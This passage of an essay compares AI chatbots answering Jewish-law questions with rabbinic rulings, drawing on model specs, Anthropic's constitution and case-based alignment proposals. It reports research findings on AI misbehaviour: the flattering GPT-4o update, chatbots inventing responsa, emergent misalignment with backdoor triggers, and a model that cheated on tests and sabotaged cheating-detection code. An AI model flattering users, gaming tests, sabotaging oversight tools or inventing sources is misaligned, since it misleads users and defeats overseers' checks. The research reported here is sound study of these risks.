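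In another test, reported in the blog post *LLM Semicha, Part I*, three chatbots from early 2025 did worse. They were given a question from the Israeli rabbinate's ordination exam about forbidden food that will become permitted if one waits, such as an egg laid on a festival. One scored three out of ten and the other two scored zero. Newer models would probably do better, and one question is weak evidence either way. But Aharon Harel, who heads an Israeli yeshiva, complains that even the most advanced models have cited responsa that do not exist, with believable titles and references. According to Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, he still consults AI almost daily, "because it gets half the things right".

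Better models may stop inventing sources, but even a system that could quote every responsum accurately would still lack information about the person asking. David Bashevkin, who hosts the 18Forty podcast on Jewish ideas, raised this with a panel on AI and Jewish law. His example was someone who begins to keep the Sabbath as a married adult, with children who do not keep it. That person may need a gentler answer than someone raised in an observant home, so that keeping the Sabbath does not wreck the family.

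One panellist replied that a chatbot's memory of a user may amount to a one-sentence note. The panel also said that a system might find an article about a rabbi who was once lenient with someone going through a hard time, and follow his example without understanding why he was lenient. People made a similar mistake about Rav's ruling on the gardeners' spades, but Rav Hisda knew the facts and could correct the mistake.

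Aryeh Klapper, an Orthodox rabbi on the panel, thought this was the wrong worry and that the question was whether an AI could give the answer a competent decisor would give at least as often as the average rabbi does. He expected this fairly soon for most questions. He compared it to taking a medical history, where a machine never loses patience or has a bad day.

He may well be right about pots. At any hour, a chatbot can ask when the pot last held hot meat and how much milk there is. A woman ashamed to tell her rabbi that she is poor may find it easier to tell a chatbot. But a rabbi who knows the family has some idea whether she would really suffer a "great loss", while a chatbot usually has only her word.

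Klapper's own objection is about responsibility. He asks who brings the sin offering if the answer is wrong, and he wants people to understand that a machine takes none of the responsibility from them. *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, an essay by the Israeli rabbinical organisation Tzohar, bases its argument on the relationship between the rabbi and the person who asks. The essay concedes that AI might learn from millions of responsa how feelings affect a ruling, and that some rabbis barely consider feelings at all.

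Sefaria's study sheet *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* quotes a rule that someone gives a ruling only when he decides an actual case that has come before him. A student who is asked in general whose opinion is the law may say what he thinks. A chatbot often answers like the student, but the user may be asking about an actual case, such as food already on the stove.

Some developers have tried to keep general teaching separate from rulings for individual cases. Gil Student, who works for the Orthodox Union, wanted its chatbot only to quote recorded lectures and link to them. The feedback was that nobody wanted this. He told a panel that a man hiking in a forest at sunset wants to know whether he can still say the afternoon prayer.

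A chatbot that must answer people it does not know needs a default for when nothing in the conversation points to a different answer. Student would make mainstream practice the default. He tells people who ask him what is mainstream, even if he does something else himself, because he wants them to feel that they belong. He recalled that Mordechai Willig, later one of the judges in the 2001 cases, told a newly observant young man to stop wearing a prayer shawl that the other Ashkenazi students did not wear. Willig knew the man, and Student thinks the answer was right for him but might not be for others. Klapper asked what would happen if the next young man was deeply attached to his family's custom. Klapper would also give most people the mainstream answer, but he would add that some people do otherwise and that this is fine.

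Islamic law raises the same difficulty, since a Muslim may follow any of four main Sunni schools. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested language models in Arabic and English on rulings from each school and on whether they declined to answer when they should. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at declining, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better at recognizing when to send someone to a scholar. All the models did worse in Arabic.

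### The same message from many people

J. Weekly describes a WhatsApp group in which someone asked whether he could walk down his hallway on the Sabbath now that the lights had motion sensors. Another member posted a screenshot of a ruling, with sources, from an AI tool called Rebbe.io. Everyone in the group could see the answer about one man's hallway and apply it to their own, much as neighbours have long repeated what the rabbi told somebody else.

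A chatbot also has a problem that a rabbi does not. Suppose a thousand people type "I heated milk in a meat pot, can we drink it?" and nothing more. They belong to different communities, and only some of them need the milk for the Sabbath. The chatbot's replies may vary a little, because developers build in some randomness, but nothing in the message distinguishes the widow from the banker. Any answer is in effect a policy for everyone who sends that message. The developer therefore has to think about the answer as Rav thought about his lecture, even though the conversation feels like a private visit to a rabbi.

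In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Since Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic advises it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and ask which response would be best overall. For some very dangerous requests, Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

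A follow-up question divides the thousand users into smaller groups. Asking "Is this for the Sabbath?" separates the people with a deadline from the rest, but only if they answer truthfully, and some of those who told the sages they had forgotten a pot on the fire were lying.

### Who may change a default

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document first issued in 2024 and revised several times, ranks its rules by who may change them. Nobody can change the highest rules in a conversation. Below them are rules that OpenAI may vary, rules that a developer may change for a product built on the model, and rules that a user may change by asking. Hints in the context can override the lowest rules, called guidelines. For example, ChatGPT should normally take an objective point of view, but a user preparing for a debate can ask for one side of the argument. Her request applies to her conversation,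 while a developer's instruction applies to everybody who uses the product.

Anthropic's constitution gives similar powers to operators, the companies that build on Claude. They can turn on behaviour that is off by default, restrict what Claude does, and expand or limit what their users may change. Anthropic explains that these instructions change the context, and therefore which action is best, without changing Claude's underlying norms. Isserles made much the same claim about his leniencies in cases of need.

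Anthropic wants Claude to scrutinize requests to unlock a behavior more than requests to be more careful. This is sensible where a mistake could hurt someone. Rabbis are less sure that strictness is safer. *AI Paskening Halacha*, an article on the Hasidic website anash.org, argues that it is wrong to forbid something unnecessarily, and that being strict on one point can lead to leniency on a related one.

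Both companies publish their general rules, which partly meets the demand that people should be able to know the rules that govern them. Operators often keep their own instructions secret. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to reveal these instructions but may not lie about having them, and it should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

However, she would have had no say in the rules. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that companies write these documents themselves and often make key decisions about them opaquely and without enough public input. Rabbis also made rules without a vote, but a community could ignore a decree or take its questions to a different rabbi. A user can change chatbots too, though only a few companies make the leading models.

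Public expectations may not settle what an AI system's default should be. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports studies in which researchers from several American universities, some of them religious, surveyed 1,125 adults on whether they expected religion to come up in answers to personal and ethical questions. The researchers want models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. This is hard when a stranger has written one sentence about a death in the family.

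If an AI system has memory, an exception it makes for a user can outlast the conversation. Suppose that a woman tells a chatbot that her husband is leaving for the front and asks whether she may embrace him. The system finds Rosensweig's answer, and its memory keeps a short note that she prefers lenient answers about the laws of menstruation. When she asks an ordinary question on the same subject a year later, the note doesn't mention that the leniency was for wartime. A rabbi could also forget the reason, but he would probably remember that there had been one, and she could remind him. She may not know what the system's note contains unless she looks.

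### From one user's approval to everybody's default

An exception made in a conversation does not by itself change the model, so the next user starts from the same defaults. The exception can change the model if the company trains on the conversation or the user's rating of it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post the following week, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some of its own testers had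 felt that something was slightly off. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of users could make the flattery worse in some cases.

Someone who has just lost a job may be right to want encouragement and to give it a thumbs-up. The rating records that she liked the answer but not why. Training on many such ratings can then lead an AI system to give the same encouragement to a man who is about to put his savings into a bad business. He is like a neighbour who follows a ruling the rabbi gave to someone else, except that he never heard about the first answer and so cannot ask whether his case is the same.

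OpenAI could at least put the old model back. No court could have done that for the rabbis' students once they had stopped memorising.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger kind of spread, in which training on one behavior changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with code that contained security flaws, without telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions on other subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, though the training examples mentioned no such ideas.

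They also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that the flaws were for a computer security class. This version did not become hostile, so the stated reason must have made the difference. A plausible explanation is that training on unexplained bad code pushes the model towards being the sort of assistant that harms people, while training on requested bad code mostly teaches it to do what the class needs.

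Researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. In a paper of that name, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training they added an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed it, the model still wrote in capitals but went back to English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make it a habit.

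Anthropic tried something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a failing program look as if it had passed its tests. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in chats but not in tasks where it acted by itself. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

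Maimonides let a court suspend a law for a time but forbade it to record the measure as law for later generations. Before reciting his blessing at night, Sofer announced that he was making an emergency ruling. The training instruction has a similar purpose, since it marks the behaviour as belonging to one setting. None of these papers makes the comparison, and it has limits. Sofer's listeners understood his announcement and could tell others about it, whereas the instruction changes what training adjusts in the model and has to be present during training.

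The comparison also holds only if the case really is special, as Sofer's was. In the experiment, nobody wanted the cheating, and the researchers called it acceptable because they could not be sure of preventing it. This is closer to the sages who let a traveller put his purse on a donkey because they were certain he would otherwise carry it.

A label can also hide a danger. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It was hostile when the phrase was present but seemed normal otherwise, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. When training ties a behaviour to one setting, anyone who recreates that setting, by accident or on purpose, may still trigger it.

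### Learning from cases

Some researchers want to guide AI systems with decided cases as well as general rules. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, began with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells his players' data and asks what his legal strategy should cover. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected how an AI should respond. For the game company, these included whether any players were children and whether advertisers also collected data.

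Next, the researchers had GPT-4 write variations of each question that changed one such fact. In one variation the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public then rate five kinds of response to each version, including refusing to answer, giving general or specific advice, and asking for more information. An AI system could consult the rated cases when it meets a new one.

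Varying one fact at a time addresses the trouble over the gardeners' spades. Anyone who had seen a second version of the case, in which the old woman was a stranger to the other gardeners, would have known that the ruling depended on her. The Talmud's editors sometimes do this by asking what the law would be if one detail were different.

The raters judge how appropriate each response is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. The third rating resembles Rav's concern, but he worried about other people hearing the answer, while the raters consider people who ask for themselves and get the same reply. Keeping the answer private would have solved Rav's problem, but it would not protect those people.

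Caputo (2024) explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* why rules alone are not enough. He uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a pushchair, or an ambulance coming for a man with a heart attack. Judges settle such questions one at a time, and their decisions gradually give the rule a meaning. An AI company that tells a model to be "good for humanity" leaves the model to interpret the phrase using whatever it learned in training.

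Caputo suggests that when members of the public vote on principles for an AI, a language model should show them examples of each principle in use, so voters can mark the ones that match what they meant. People with different principles might agree on many cases. He admits that nobody has tested this, and that a model asked for examples may produce only typical ones, leaving out unusual cases such as the ambulance.

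*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models with judges. Precedent guides a judge as training data guides a model, and both need something more when past cases conflict. But a judge gives reasons that later judges can examine, while a model's training data contains millions of outcomes with no indication of which were exceptions.

The legal theory in these proposals comes mostly from English and American courts, where a decided case can bind later judges. Caputo's 2024 paper does not draw on Jewish law. Halakha would be an awkward model for the proposals in one respect, since Rava told his students not to learn from his verdicts after his death, and the Talmud warns people not to infer practical law from something they have seen done. It might still be a reminder that a case is safe to learn from only if someone has written down which facts decided it.

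Jewish commercial law in America has few published decisions, so people who sign a contract cannot predict how a rabbinical court will read it. Klapper proposes that an AI invent a thousand disputes, each with a possible ruling. The judges of the Beth Din of America would review them and endorse the rulings they would have given themselves, perhaps 750. Lawyers could then consult the endorsed rulings as precedents.

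This would reverse the Talmud's warning, because the judges would be making practical law out of study. It makes more sense for contracts than for rulings about meat, because the parties to a contract mainly need to know what to expect and can write different terms if they dislike the precedent. The judges would also have read every case. Klapper's greatest fear is that in thirty years halakha will be full of precedents from machines that no rabbi can explain.
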